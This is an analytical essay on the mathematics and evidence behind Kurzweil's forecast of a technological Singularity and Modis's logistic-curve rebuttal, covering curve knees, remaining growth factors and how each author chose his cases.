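# The knee of the curve: Kurzweil's explosion, Modis's factor of 100, and the historical record

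## Exponential curves, logistic curves and where a knee could lie

The knee of a curve is the point where a rising curve seems to turn from nearly flat to steep. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, holds that technological progress is exponential and becomes explosive after its knee. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecasts a "Singularity" around 2045, a period of machine-driven change so fast that it would transform human life. Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster who reviewed the book, answered in 2006 that growth in the real world follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic, which looks exponential at first and levels off later. If Modis is right, a quantity at its knee has less than a hundredfold increase left.

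Much of this dispute is about facts, but some of it is about mathematics: whether an exponential curve has a knee, whether a logistic curve has one, and how much growth remains beyond it.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period of time. The formula is

X(t) = X₀ · e^(rt)

where X₀ is the level at time zero, r is the growth rate and e is the constant 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, and it never changes. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year. It needs 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years, to grow tenfold. Such growth adds up quickly. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from the university's centre for technology policy, takes the example of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months. That is 60% a year, and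 the 33 doublings of roughly fifty years come to a factor of about ten billion.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln X = ln X₀ + rt, which is the equation of a straight line. Every exponential is therefore straight on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points to this plot as a trivial proof that exponentials have no knee.

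Moving forward along an exponential by a given number of years multiplies its height by the same factor wherever you start. Any twenty-year window of the curve therefore looks the same when stretched to fill the page. Observers in different centuries, looking back along the same exponential, would all see half their present level one doubling time ago and about a thousandth of it ten doubling times ago, so the distant past would look flat to each of them and the recent past steep.

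### The bend on the page

On an ordinary linear plot the eye does see a bend, and calculus can say exactly where it is. Curvature measures how quickly a drawn line changes direction. For a curve y(x) it equals |y″| / (1 + y′²)^(3/2), where y′ is the slope and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For y = e^x both are equal to e^x, so the curvature is

e^x / (1 + e^(2x))^(3/2)

The curvature of y = e^x is tiny on the far left, where the curve is almost horizontal, and on the far right, where it is almost vertical, with one peak in between. A worked solution in the University of Washington's *Mid-Term Exam Number Two* (2006) finds the peak by setting the derivative of the curvature to zero, which requires 2e^(2x) = 1. The curve therefore bends most sharply at x = ½ ln ½, or about −0.35. Its height and slope there are both 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it climbs at about 35 degrees.

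A real chart has units, and these decide where the 35-degree point falls. Suppose a chart allots h centimetres to each year and v centimetres to each unit of the quantity. The slope on the paper is then (v/h) · rX, and the bend is again sharpest where this slope is 1/√2. Solving for the level gives

X at the bend = h / (√2 · r · v)

The vertical scale v is in the denominator, so drawing each unit ten times taller lowers the bend to a tenth of its former level, which the quantity passed 3.3 doubling times earlier. With a two-year doubling time, the "knee" moves about 6.6 years earlier even though the data have not changed.

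Where an exponential curve appears to bend most sharply depends on the scale of the chart. On a chart ten centimetres square that covers 2000 to 2020, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years has its sharpest bend in September 2006 if the vertical axis stops at 100, in the spring of 2013 if it stops at 1,000, and around the start of 2020 if it stops at 10,000. Most charts fit the vertical axis to the latest value, which places the bend a fixed interval before the present. If the chart is redrawn five years later with a window of the same length, the bend also moves forward five years, so the knee always seems to have happened recently.

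The date of a knee read off a linear plot of an exponential depends on how the plot is drawn. Kurzweil's claim can be meaningful only if "knee" refers to something other than the curve's shape, such as the level at which a technology begins to matter to most people.

### The logistic curve

The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced the logistic function in 1838 to describe populations that cannot grow for ever. Its rule is that growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the room that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field, an example Modis uses, multiply slowly at first because there are few rabbits and slowly at the end because there is little grass to spare. The equation that follows from the rule is

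X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out. The midpoint t₀ is when X reaches half of M, and a sets the steepness. The level as a share of the ceiling, p = X/M, is called the penetration. The percentage growth rate is a(1 − p). It starts at a and falls in a straight line as the level rises, to half of a at the midpoint and to zero at the ceiling. GraphPad, a maker of statistical software, defines the logistic model by this linear fall. It also offers a simple test for data, which is to plot the percentage growth rate against the level. An exponential gives a horizontal line, and a logistic gives a line that slopes down to zero at the ceiling.

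Absolute growth per year, by contrast, rises until the midpoint, where it is aM/4, and then declines. Mathematicians call the midpoint the inflection point, which causes confusion because business writers use the term for almost the opposite. *Inflection points and industry change* (Phillips, Hwang and Limprayoon, 2016) traces the popular usage to Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, who used "strategic inflection point" to mean a moment of upheaval that could kill a company.

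How long does a logistic pass for an exponential? Far to the left of the midpoint the 1 in the denominator hardly counts, and the formula shrinks to M · e^(a(t − t₀)). This is the matching exponential. Dividing it by the logistic gives 1/(1 − p), so the exponential exceeds the logistic by

p / (1 − p)

of the current level. That is 11% at a penetration of 10%, 15% at 13%, and 100% at the midpoint, where the exponential is already passing the ceiling. Modis tabulates the same percentages but describes them as fractions of the ceiling, which they are not. Measured against the ceiling, the gap at 13% penetration is only about 2%.

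A logistic curve's ceiling therefore has very little effect on its early growth. If two processes are at the same level with the same steepness a, but one has a ceiling 100 times above that level and the other 1,000 times, their growth rates are 0.99a and 0.999a. Few historical statistics are good enough to tell these apart. The essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* attributes the difficulty of forecasting S-shaped curves to having to estimate the strength of a dampening term that may be invisible in the early data. Rządkowski, Głażewska and Sawińska (2014), in *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications*, give a similar warning about least squares, the usual method of fitting curves. On a short series, very different ceilings can fit almost equally well.

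### How much growth is left

The remaining factor is the ceiling divided by the present level, or 1/p. The table lists it with the excess of the matching exponential and the time left until the midpoint. That time is log₂((1 − p)/p) initial doubling times, where an initial doubling time, ln 2 / a, is the doubling time at the very start of the process.

| Penetration | Remaining factor | Excess of the matching exponential | Initial doubling times to the midpoint |
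|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 6.6 |
| 3% | 33 | 3% | 5.0 |
| 7% | 14 | 8% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 11% | 3.2 |
| 13% | 7.7 | 15% | 2.7 |
| 28% | 3.6 | 39% | 1.4 |

The first row uses a hundredfold remaining factor, the figure at issue between Kurzweil and Modis. A quantity that starts at 1% of its ceiling with an initial doubling time of two years reaches the midpoint after 6.6 of those doubling times, or a little over thirteen years. It has then grown fiftyfold, whereas an exponential would have grown 99-fold, so the logistic is about one doubling behind. Only one doubling remains after the midpoint, and the next thirteen years take the quantity from 50% of the ceiling to 99%.

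Both stretches add the same amount, 49% of the ceiling. Whether the second looks like stagnation depends on whether one measures growth in ratios or in units, and people on the two sides of an argument about "explosive" growth may well be measuring it differently. The remaining factor also doesn't determine how long the growth takes. A fiftyfold rise in thirteen years would feel explosive to anyone living through it, even if growth had a ceiling. With a doubling time of 25 years, more typical of a national economy than of a computer chip, the same rise would take about 166 years.

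### Where a logistic has a knee

An exponential's acceleration increases for ever, but a logistic's acceleration peaks at 21% of the ceiling, when the quantity can still grow by a factor of 4.7. With M and a set to 1, the logistic's speed of growth is p(1 − p), its acceleration is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), and the rate at which the acceleration changes is p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²). The acceleration peaks where this last expression first reaches zero, at p = ½ − √3/6, or 0.211.

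Unlike the bend on an exponential, this point stays at the same date when the vertical scale changes, because rescaling multiplies every acceleration by the same number. Levinson (2026), in *The 'b's' Knees*, distinguishes it from the point of greatest curvature, which depends on the slope as well as the acceleration. The visible bend of a logistic is at the point of greatest curvature, so it still moves when the axes are rescaled. On a very flat plot it nearly coincides with the 21% point, and stretching the plot vertically moves it earlier.

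The point of greatest acceleration is only one candidate for the knee. Levinson, who studies the spread of transport systems, compares several rules that researchers use to date the start of rapid growth. One rule draws the tangent at the midpoint and follows it down to zero. With the ceiling set to 1 and time measured in units of 1/a, the tangent has a slope of ¼ and passes through ½, so it meets zero two units before the midpoint. The logistic is then at 11.9% of its ceiling and can still grow by a factor of 8.4. Other researchers use 10% or 15% of the ceiling. When Levinson had a computer fit three connected straight lines to an artificial logistic centred on 2012, the first break came at 2006.36, close to the tangent rule's 2006.29 and almost two years before the point of greatest acceleration. Levinson concludes that these dates usually come from convention rather than theory, and choosing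 a rule amounts to choosing a percentage of the ceiling.

Higher derivatives give even earlier points. Rządkowski and colleagues find characteristic points at 9.2% and 4.1% of the ceiling, which leave room for further growth by factors of about 11 and 24. None of these rules gives a point near 1% of the ceiling, so placing the knee there, with a factor of 100 remaining, needs a justification beyond the curve's geometry.

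Rządkowski and colleagues were interested in the 21% point because it can be used to estimate a curve's ceiling well before the midpoint. Once the moment of greatest acceleration can be identified, the estimate is the level at that moment divided by 0.211. They tried this on mobile phone subscriptions in Germany, which rose from 0.17 per inhabitant in 1998 to 0.28 in 1999 and 0.58 in 2000. Acceleration peaked in 1999, which gave an estimated ceiling of 1.33. By 2013 the actual figure was about 1.30.

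That estimate is impressively accurate but fragile. An acceleration computed from annual data spans three years, and the analyst has to choose which year to assign it to. Rządkowski and colleagues assigned the German peak to the middle year. If they had assigned it to the last year, which they also allow, the ceiling would have been 0.58/0.211, or 2.75 subscriptions per inhabitant. For Slovakia, where the peak was less distinct, their estimates range from 0.57 to 1.89. The method also requires a quantity to have passed 21% of its ceiling, so it can't be used for one that is still at 1%.

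### Growth faster than exponential

Some claims in this dispute concern curves that grow faster than any exponential. In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises exponentially, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic plot. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the level. The simplest case is X = C/(T − t), which goes to infinity at date T.

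Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Princeton CITP explains that a literal singularity requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking and eventually reaches zero. The doubling time must also shrink fast enough. On a hyperbolic curve each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 16 years, all of them together take no more than 32. On a double exponential the doubling times eventually shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. That series has no finite sum, so the curve reaches every level but never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of self-improving AI systems, treats such growth as an important and neglected class. It finds that a true singularity is harder to produce than recent economic models had suggested, because the time from one improvement to the next would have to fall rapidly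 towards zero.

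## What Kurzweil says happens at the knee

Kurzweil defines the knee by what people notice rather than by geometry. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calls it "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable". He says the trend becomes explosive shortly afterward. He predicts that before the middle of the century, technology will be growing so fast that its curve looks almost vertical, although the growth rates will still be finite. In 2005, he thought the world was just beginning to reach the knee.

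Kurzweil had said much the same three years earlier, in a panel discussion that *Partisan Review* printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). He said then that the explosion happens at the knee itself, and that "a lot of different areas" were reaching it.

Kurzweil's 2005 book also includes a chart of the knee. It plots "technology capability" from 0 to 160 against time from 0 to 10, with no units on either axis, and labels the bend in the curve. The position of such a bend depends on the chart's scale, so the claim has to rest on the verbal definition.

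### Which trends are at the knee

Kurzweil says two trends were beginning to reach the knee in 2005. One is the capacity of information technology, which includes computing power per dollar, memory and bandwidth. The other is the rate of paradigm shifts, meaning how often people replace one fundamental technical approach with another. Paradigm shifts are harder to count than capacity, so Kurzweil relies on lists of historical milestones and on how quickly people take up inventions. He told the 2002 panel that electricity and the telephone took decades to reach a quarter of Americans, while the World Wide Web took a few years.

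Kurzweil estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. He calculates that the twentieth century therefore achieved about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000. These totals follow if each whole decade is counted at its final pace. If the pace doubles smoothly instead, the figures are about 14 years and 14,800 years. Either way, the ratio is about a thousand because the pace doubles ten times in a century. The same ratio holds between any two consecutive centuries of such a trend, whether or not it has reached a knee.

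The two trends also double at very different rates. Kurzweil put the doubling time of computing power per dollar at about one year in 2001. Seven doublings would then take seven years for computing and seventy for the rate of paradigm shifts, so an explosion "shortly after" 2005 would mean about 2012 or 2075, depending on the trend.

### Why growth should keep speeding up

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes the explosion to the law of that name, which he applies to any evolutionary process, biological or technological. Each stage produces better tools, which the next stage uses. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so a better computer lets them build its successor sooner. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which raises the growth rate itself.

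Kurzweil accepts that any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and runs out of potential. He expects a new method to take over at that point, so that a series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. He denies that the whole series will level off any time soon.

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts the better tools and the extra money into equations. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

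V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows by the same percentage every year, so the solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t). Kurzweil then adds spending on computation, N, which itself grows exponentially as c₃ · e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, and the solution becomes

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)]

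This is double exponential growth. (The 2001 essay printed a different solution, with time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly.)

The model explains why growth might accelerate, but it doesn't match Kurzweil's own numbers well. In the equations, computing's growth rate rises in proportion to spending. Kurzweil expects yearly spending on computation to go from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, which would raise the growth rate tenfold in about 25 years. In the formula he fits to twentieth-century machines, the growth rate rises only 3.4-fold in a century. His forecast dates follow the fitted formula, so they depend more on extrapolation than on the model's mechanism.

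Whether spending keeps growing is uncertain. The economist John Quiggin, who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, explains in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) that it depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If halving the price of computation exactly doubles the amount people buy, total spending stays the same. Quiggin writes that the elasticity has been so close to this level for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. Under those conditions, spending on computing can still grow exponentially, but only as fast as the economy does.

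### Equations that reach infinity

Some of the equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. If knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to its square, as in dW/dt = W², it follows a hyperbolic curve and becomes infinite at a finite date. W also becomes infinite at a finite date with any other power above 1, and with dW/dt = C^W for any constant C greater than 1.

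These cases are closer to Kurzweil's main model than they may seem. He calls it conservative to assume that power is proportional to knowledge, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But if power is proportional to knowledge raised to an exponent even slightly above 1, such as W^1.01, the first model reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil rejects that outcome because the data so far fit a double exponential and because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite.

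The second reason is an appeal to a ceiling, and his equations contain none. Putting one in takes a single extra factor. If M is the most knowledge that can ever accumulate, then

dW/dt = c₁c₂W(1 − W/M)

is the logistic equation, and while W is far below M its solution is almost identical to Kurzweil's exponential. The feedback he describes is therefore compatible with either curve. The dispute is about the size of M.

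### The chessboard and the lily pads

Kurzweil explains exponential growth with two old parables, and they leave very different amounts of room after the point where people start to notice.

The 2001 essay tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. After 32 squares the inventor has about 4 billion grains, one large field's worth, and the emperor starts to take notice. All 64 squares would require 18 million trillion grains. At ten grains per square inch, that takes rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth, oceans included. Kurzweil adds that computer performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, which would put computers at the start of the second half of the board.

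That comparison depends on where one starts counting. The same essay traces the growth of computing back to the 1890 US census, and counting from there would put computers further along the board. Nothing in computing corresponds to the 64th square, either. In one ending of the story the emperor goes bankrupt, and in the other the inventor is beheaded, so in both the doubling reaches some kind of limit. On Kurzweil's figures, the rice would cover the whole planet by about the 63rd square.

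The parable in the 2005 book is about a lake owner who wants to protect the fish from lily pads, which double in number every few days. For months he sees only tiny patches. He leaves on holiday when the pads cover less than 1% of the lake, and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and the fish dead. Kurzweil notes that seven doublings were enough, because they multiply the pads 128-fold.

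Kurzweil tells this story to show how suddenly exponential growth can arrive, but the growth in it also has a ceiling. The lake is full after the seventh doubling, so pads that start at 1/128 of the lake, or 0.8%, can grow only by a factor of 128. If the knee is the point at which the owner would have noticed the pads, it comes later. At 6% coverage, for example, only four doublings are left. The parable therefore puts the ceiling at no more than roughly 100 times the level at the knee, which is about the limit Modis proposes for real growth.

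Real lilies would also slow down as they ran out of open water. If their growth followed a logistic curve, they would cover only about half the lake in the same few weeks, and the owner would come home with some time left to act.

### The objection that exponentials have no knee

As soon as the book appeared, readers objected that an exponential has no knee. Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired*, developed the point in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on the blog The Technium. Kelly accepts that technology is accelerating but argues that the near-vertical part of the curve is an illusion, because on a linear chart it always appears at the latest date plotted. He says Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later with a preface in which he stands by it.

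In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) maintains that exponential growth becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels", though he concedes that mathematically it is smooth and looks the same at every point. He also says that infinity is irrelevant, because his metaphor for the Singularity is the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see.

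Kurzweil's example is the Arpanet, the American research network from which the internet developed. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million, and that growth changed the world, even though the two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot.

This reply redefines the knee as the level at which the consequences of growth become large, rather than a feature of the curve's shape. If a technology transforms society at 10 million nodes, it reaches that level on the same date whatever axes the chart uses. Kelly's objection therefore refutes the knee in Kurzweil's drawing but not this version.

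The threshold doesn't need to be very exact, either, if growth is fast. Kurzweil makes this argument about the human brain. If the brain were a thousand times more complex than he assumes, computers would match it only about nine years later than he forecasts, and if it were a billion times more complex, about 24 years later. But for a trend that doubles once a decade, a thousandfold error shifts the date by a century. The threshold reading therefore works much better for computing than for the rate of paradigm shifts.

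Another difficulty is that someone has to specify the transformative level in advance. This was possible in chess because the world champion's strength was a fixed standard that anyone could have named beforehand. Garry Kasparov, then the champion, scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. If computing power doubled every year, as Kurzweil says, it grew only 32-fold in that time. No comparable standard exists for "technology" as a whole. Kurzweil identified 10 million nodes as the transformative level for the internet only after the transformation had happened.

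Chess also illustrates that a threshold is crossed only once. After a computer can beat the champion, doubling its power again doesn't cross that threshold again. The consequences can be explosive only if they keep growing after the threshold, and Kurzweil's network example only partly supports the claim that they do. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he estimates that the value of a network of n nodes to each user is proportional to log n. By that formula, growing from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 benefits each user as much as growing from 10 million to 20 million. The later doubling has a bigger total effect because it reaches a thousand times as many users, but the number of people left to reach is finite.

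So the threshold reading still supports a more modest claim, that smooth growth can have sudden effects. But we can't infer from it how much growth remains. A technology may become transformative at 1% of its ceiling or at 50%, and people living through it would notice the change either way.

### Kurzweil's answer on limits

Kurzweil discusses limits to growth in a section of his 2005 book called "The Criticism from Malthus", after the English economist who warned that population would outgrow the food supply. He illustrates the criticism with rabbits in Australia, which multiply exponentially until food and space run out. He agrees that information technology has limits, but argues that it won't reach them until long after the Singularity.

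In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued more generally that technological evolution draws on two relatively unbounded resources, unlike rabbits, which depend on a limited supply of grass. The first is the growing order of the process itself, since each stage supplies better tools to the next. The second is the variety of the surrounding world, including human ingenuity and changing markets, which keeps providing new options.

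By 2005 Kurzweil had added estimates from physics. A kilogram of matter contains about 10²⁵ atoms and could store about 10²⁷ bits. Each bit could change state at least 10¹⁵ times a second, so the kilogram could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second without producing significant heat. The table compares this rate with the other quantities in his argument.

| System | Calculations per second |
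|---|---|
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ |
| Computers produced in a year by the mid-2040s | 10³⁵ |
| One kilogram of matter, kept cold | 10⁴² |
| One kilogram of matter, allowed to get hot | 10⁵⁰ |
| The solar system | 10⁷⁰ |
| The universe | 10⁹⁰ |

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045 based on the third row. He forecasts that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by then, though his fitted formula reaches that figure slightly later, in 2049. At $1 trillion of spending a year, the world would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains annually. At the limit for cold matter, a tenth of a milligram could provide all the capacity added in a year. If the ceiling is at the physical limit, computing will have reached only a minute fraction of it by the Singularity, and the logistic curve will still be indistinguishable from an exponential.

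These figures are upper bounds, however, and growth can stop far below them. Physics would allow rabbits to multiply until they had used up every suitable atom on Earth, but they run out of grass first. The cost of factories, the supply of energy or the demand that Quiggin discusses could likewise limit the growth of computing. Kurzweil's calculation shows that physics doesn't rule out his forecast, but his argument that growth will continue that far depends on new paradigms arriving whenever old ones are exhausted.

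Kurzweil's formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005. Reaching the 10²⁶ he forecasts for the Singularity requires an increase by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵, or 51 doublings. That is far more than the seven doublings that fill the lake, and also more than the 32 in the second half of the chessboard. If computing power per dollar could grow only by another factor of 100 after 2005, it would fall short of the Singularity level by a factor of 20 trillion.

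### The 2024 restatement

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the date of 2045 and repeats that exponential growth doesn't imply infinity. He now places humanity further along the curve, entering the culmination of a transition that was in its early stages in 2005. He writes that the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s, and that trends people barely noticed at the start of the century now affect billions of lives.

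This fits the earlier book if 2005 is the knee and the early 2020s are the explosion that was to follow. But "shortly after" then means more than fifteen years, and the wording is again open to Kelly's objection. Others have since put the turning point later. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the world has now entered a period in which AI drives change faster than people can keep up.

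The 2024 book gives one measurement of growth since the supposed knee. Kurzweil calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, which is 13.5 doublings, or one roughly every 16 months. This is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, and the total increase is only about a twentieth of what his double exponential formula gives for the same period. It is also more than a hundred times what a remaining factor of 100 would have allowed.

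## How Modis reaches a factor of less than 100

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth eventually levels off, but he expects this to happen long after the Singularity. Modis (2006) took up this point in *The Singularity Myth*, his review of Kurzweil's book for the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. He asked how far along the curve we are if it is really a logistic.

The usual way to estimate a ceiling is to fit a logistic to the data, but this works badly while the curve still looks exponential. Modis instead looked for well-documented historical growth processes, identified the level at which people had begun to see an explosion in each one, and compared that level with its ceiling. If the ratio was similar in every case, he could apply it to computing.

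### Three cases and some rounding

Modis starts from the premise that all natural growth follows a logistic curve and nothing follows a pure exponential. He includes actual explosions, which have a beginning, a mature phase and an end, so their running total traces a steep S. On this premise, every exponential trend is the early part of a logistic, and its knee lies at some percentage of that logistic's ceiling.

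Modis uses three cases to find the percentage. He dates the knee of world population to 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, or 28% of the forecast ceiling of 9 billion. Some historians date the start of the population explosion to the mid-seventeenth century, when there were about 700 million people, which would be 8% of the ceiling. For cumulative US oil production, he puts the knee at 10%.

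The third case is the number of transistors on Intel's processors. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore expected five more generations of chips before the technology reached its limits. Five doublings make a factor of 32, but because logistic growth slows gradually, Modis takes the remaining factor to be about 30 at most. That puts the current level, which he treats as the knee, at around 3% of the ceiling.

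The knee therefore lies between 3% and 28% of the ceiling, which leaves room for growth by a factor of 3.6 to about 30. Modis observes that 30 is less than two orders of magnitude, or 100. From then on he writes "less than 100", and he calls this the upper limit for all trends that display a knee.

Modis's factor of 100 is an upper bound that he reached by rounding up, and none of his cases comes near it. A popular summary of the dispute nevertheless says he predicted that a quantity at its knee will grow by another factor of 100. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (2014) similarly treats another of his upper bounds as a predicted value. Modis had written that computers would end up below 10²⁵ operations per second, but the paper gives 10²⁵ as the value they will reach.

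### Where the ceilings come from

Two of the three ceilings were themselves forecasts. World population had not reached 9 billion in 2006, and the ceiling for transistors was based on Moore's estimate of how many generations were left.

In the transistor case, Modis put the knee at the present because Kurzweil had written that Moore's law was one of the trends approaching its knee. The case therefore combines a claim by Kurzweil that Modis is disputing with a forecast by Moore, and doesn't record a moment when people noticed an explosion. It also sets the upper end of the range. Without it, the largest factor would be 13, from the seventeenth-century date for population.

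By 2007, Modis had by his own count fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warned that fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling because they flatten the curve as early as the data allow. To compensate, he makes several fits and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low ten years later. He estimates that if the data cover half the curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the ceiling is typically uncertain by 20%, at a confidence level of 95%.

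If the estimated ceiling is too low, the knee looks further along the curve than it is, and the remaining growth factor comes out too small. An error of 20% hardly matters to a bound of 100, but the choice of historical period matters much more. In his 2012 chapter, Modis fits a second logistic to world population, using data since the time of Christ, and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. On this curve, the population of 1950 was at 0.14% of its ceiling and could still grow by a factor of 700. At the bottom of the error range the factor would be 175, still above the bound of 100.

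Modis doesn't think the two fits contradict each other. The twentieth-century curve could be one in a series of S-curves, with more to follow. But then the limit of 100 applies only to that curve, while Kurzweil's thesis is about the whole series. Kurzweil already agrees that each computing paradigm reaches a limit.

Modis's conditions for using a logistic support the same conclusion. He requires a well-defined "species" that can multiply, stays genetically stable, and competes for a limited resource. He thinks the Soviet Union meets this description better than the United States, because people from different cultures kept arriving in America and changing it. By that standard, the shrinking of transistors on a chip is a reasonable candidate for a single logistic, but computing as a whole is a poor one because it has passed from electromechanical machines through vacuum tubes to integrated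 circuits.

Modis answers that cascades don't sustain runaway growth. In his 2011 synopsis, *There Will Be No Singularity*, he points out that successive S-curves have slow periods between them, during which "things" regroup and reorganise. He also holds that the envelope curve of a cascade eventually levels off too. Both points may be true, but we can't determine from them, or from the three cases, how high the envelope goes.

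### Who decides where the knee is

Modis criticises Kurzweil for using a knee that moves with the scale of the chart. He adds that defining the knee as a level most observers would call high is "clearly a source of bias". But in his own cases, he circles the knees on his charts where they seem reasonable to him. In the population case, the two candidate dates for the knee are three centuries apart and give remaining factors of 3.6 and 13.

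The way he selects cases also tends to produce a sample with small remaining factors, even if large ones are common. Only a process with a known or widely accepted ceiling can enter the sample, and most such processes are either well advanced or close to a limit that experts can see. If people had noticed a trend a century ago at a thousandth of its eventual ceiling, and it were still growing exponentially today, it couldn't be in the sample because nobody would know its ceiling.

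The rule is still somewhat plausible, because in some processes whatever makes the growth noticeable also limits it. The owner of the lake in Kurzweil's parable notices the lily pads once they cover a visible part of the water, and they stop spreading when they run out of water to cover. He would be unlikely to notice them when they covered a millionth of the lake. Population growth is partly like this, since crowding is one of the things that draws attention to it.

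Computing is different because people notice its growth when it changes their work or daily lives, while its limit depends on physics, the cost of factories and the demand for calculation. There is no obvious reason why the level at which people notice it should be a fixed percentage of that limit.

### The narrower range of 2011 and 2012

In the 2011 synopsis, Modis replaced his three cases with two general limits, which place the knee between about 10% and 13% of the ceiling. He argues that a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its final growth can't have a very serious impact on society, and that by about 13% the logistic differs from the matching exponential by 15%, which is difficult to overlook. Growth from the knee to the ceiling is therefore a factor of between 7 and 10.

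The limit at 13% depends on how large a difference one considers obvious. If the matching exponential exceeds the logistic by a fraction d of the current level, the remaining factor is

1/p = 1 + 1/d

This comes to 7.7 when d is 15%, 21 when d is 5%, and 101 when d is 1%. Modis concedes in 2012 that the choice of d is a matter of judgment, and prints a table of deviations so that readers can decide for themselves.

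Modis mislabels those deviations as fractions of the ceiling, which matters because the argument is about what people can see. On a linear chart tall enough to show the whole S-curve, few people would notice the gap between the exponential and the S-curve at 13% penetration, where it is 2% of the ceiling. The gap reaches 15% of the ceiling at 32% penetration, which leaves room to grow by a factor of 3.1.

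Real observers also have no matching exponential to compare with. They fit an exponential to the data they have, and it can stay close to the data for longer than the matching one would. Modis found that an exponential fitted his oil figures about as well as a logistic until 1951, when penetration was around 20%. People also may not notice a trend before it starts to slow. At the 28% penetration that Modis gave for population in 2006, the matching exponential was already 39% above the logistic.

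Modis bases the 10% limit on what he calls infant mortality. A tree seedling that has reached less than a tenth of its final height is vulnerable to rabbits, or to being stepped on by a larger animal. This analogy concerns the wrong thing, because it is about a seedling's chance of survival, whereas the knee is about how much a growing thing affects everything around it. A fragile process can still have large effects. Modis himself remarks at the end of the 2012 chapter that the significance of nuclear energy was clear long before anyone had made it work.

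The analogy also depends on measuring trees by height. A tree with a tenth of its final height and the same proportions has a thousandth of its final volume. If we measured trees by volume, infancy would end at 0.1% of final size and the remaining growth factor would be 1,000.

The same difficulty affects the oil case, where Modis measures cumulative production. On a logistic curve, yearly growth as a share of its peak is 4p(1 − p), where p is the cumulative total as a share of its ceiling. At the knee, when cumulative output is at 10% of its ceiling, it can still grow by a factor of 10, but yearly output is already at 36% of its peak and can grow by a factor of only 2.8. Switching from cumulative to yearly output makes the factor smaller, while the change of measure in the seedling case makes it larger.

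By 2012 the three cases were back, with different figures:

| Case | Penetration at the knee, 2006 | Penetration at the knee, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28%, or 8% on the earlier date | 8% |
| US oil, cumulative production | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per processor | 3% | 12.5% |

Modis dropped the 1950 knee for population. He moved the start of the population explosion from the middle of the seventeenth century to the middle of the nineteenth but kept the figure at 8%, although the 1.2 billion people of 1850 would be 13% of the 9 billion he had used as the ceiling. For oil he now put the knee in the early 1930s, by which time cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. For transistors he counted three remaining generations instead of five and again put the knee at the current level, which moved it to a later date.

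The new range is 7% to 13%, which gives a factor of at most 14. Modis presents the cases as confirming a lower limit "of the order of 10%", although two of the three are below 10%. In his abstract, he describes the remaining potential as one order of magnitude.

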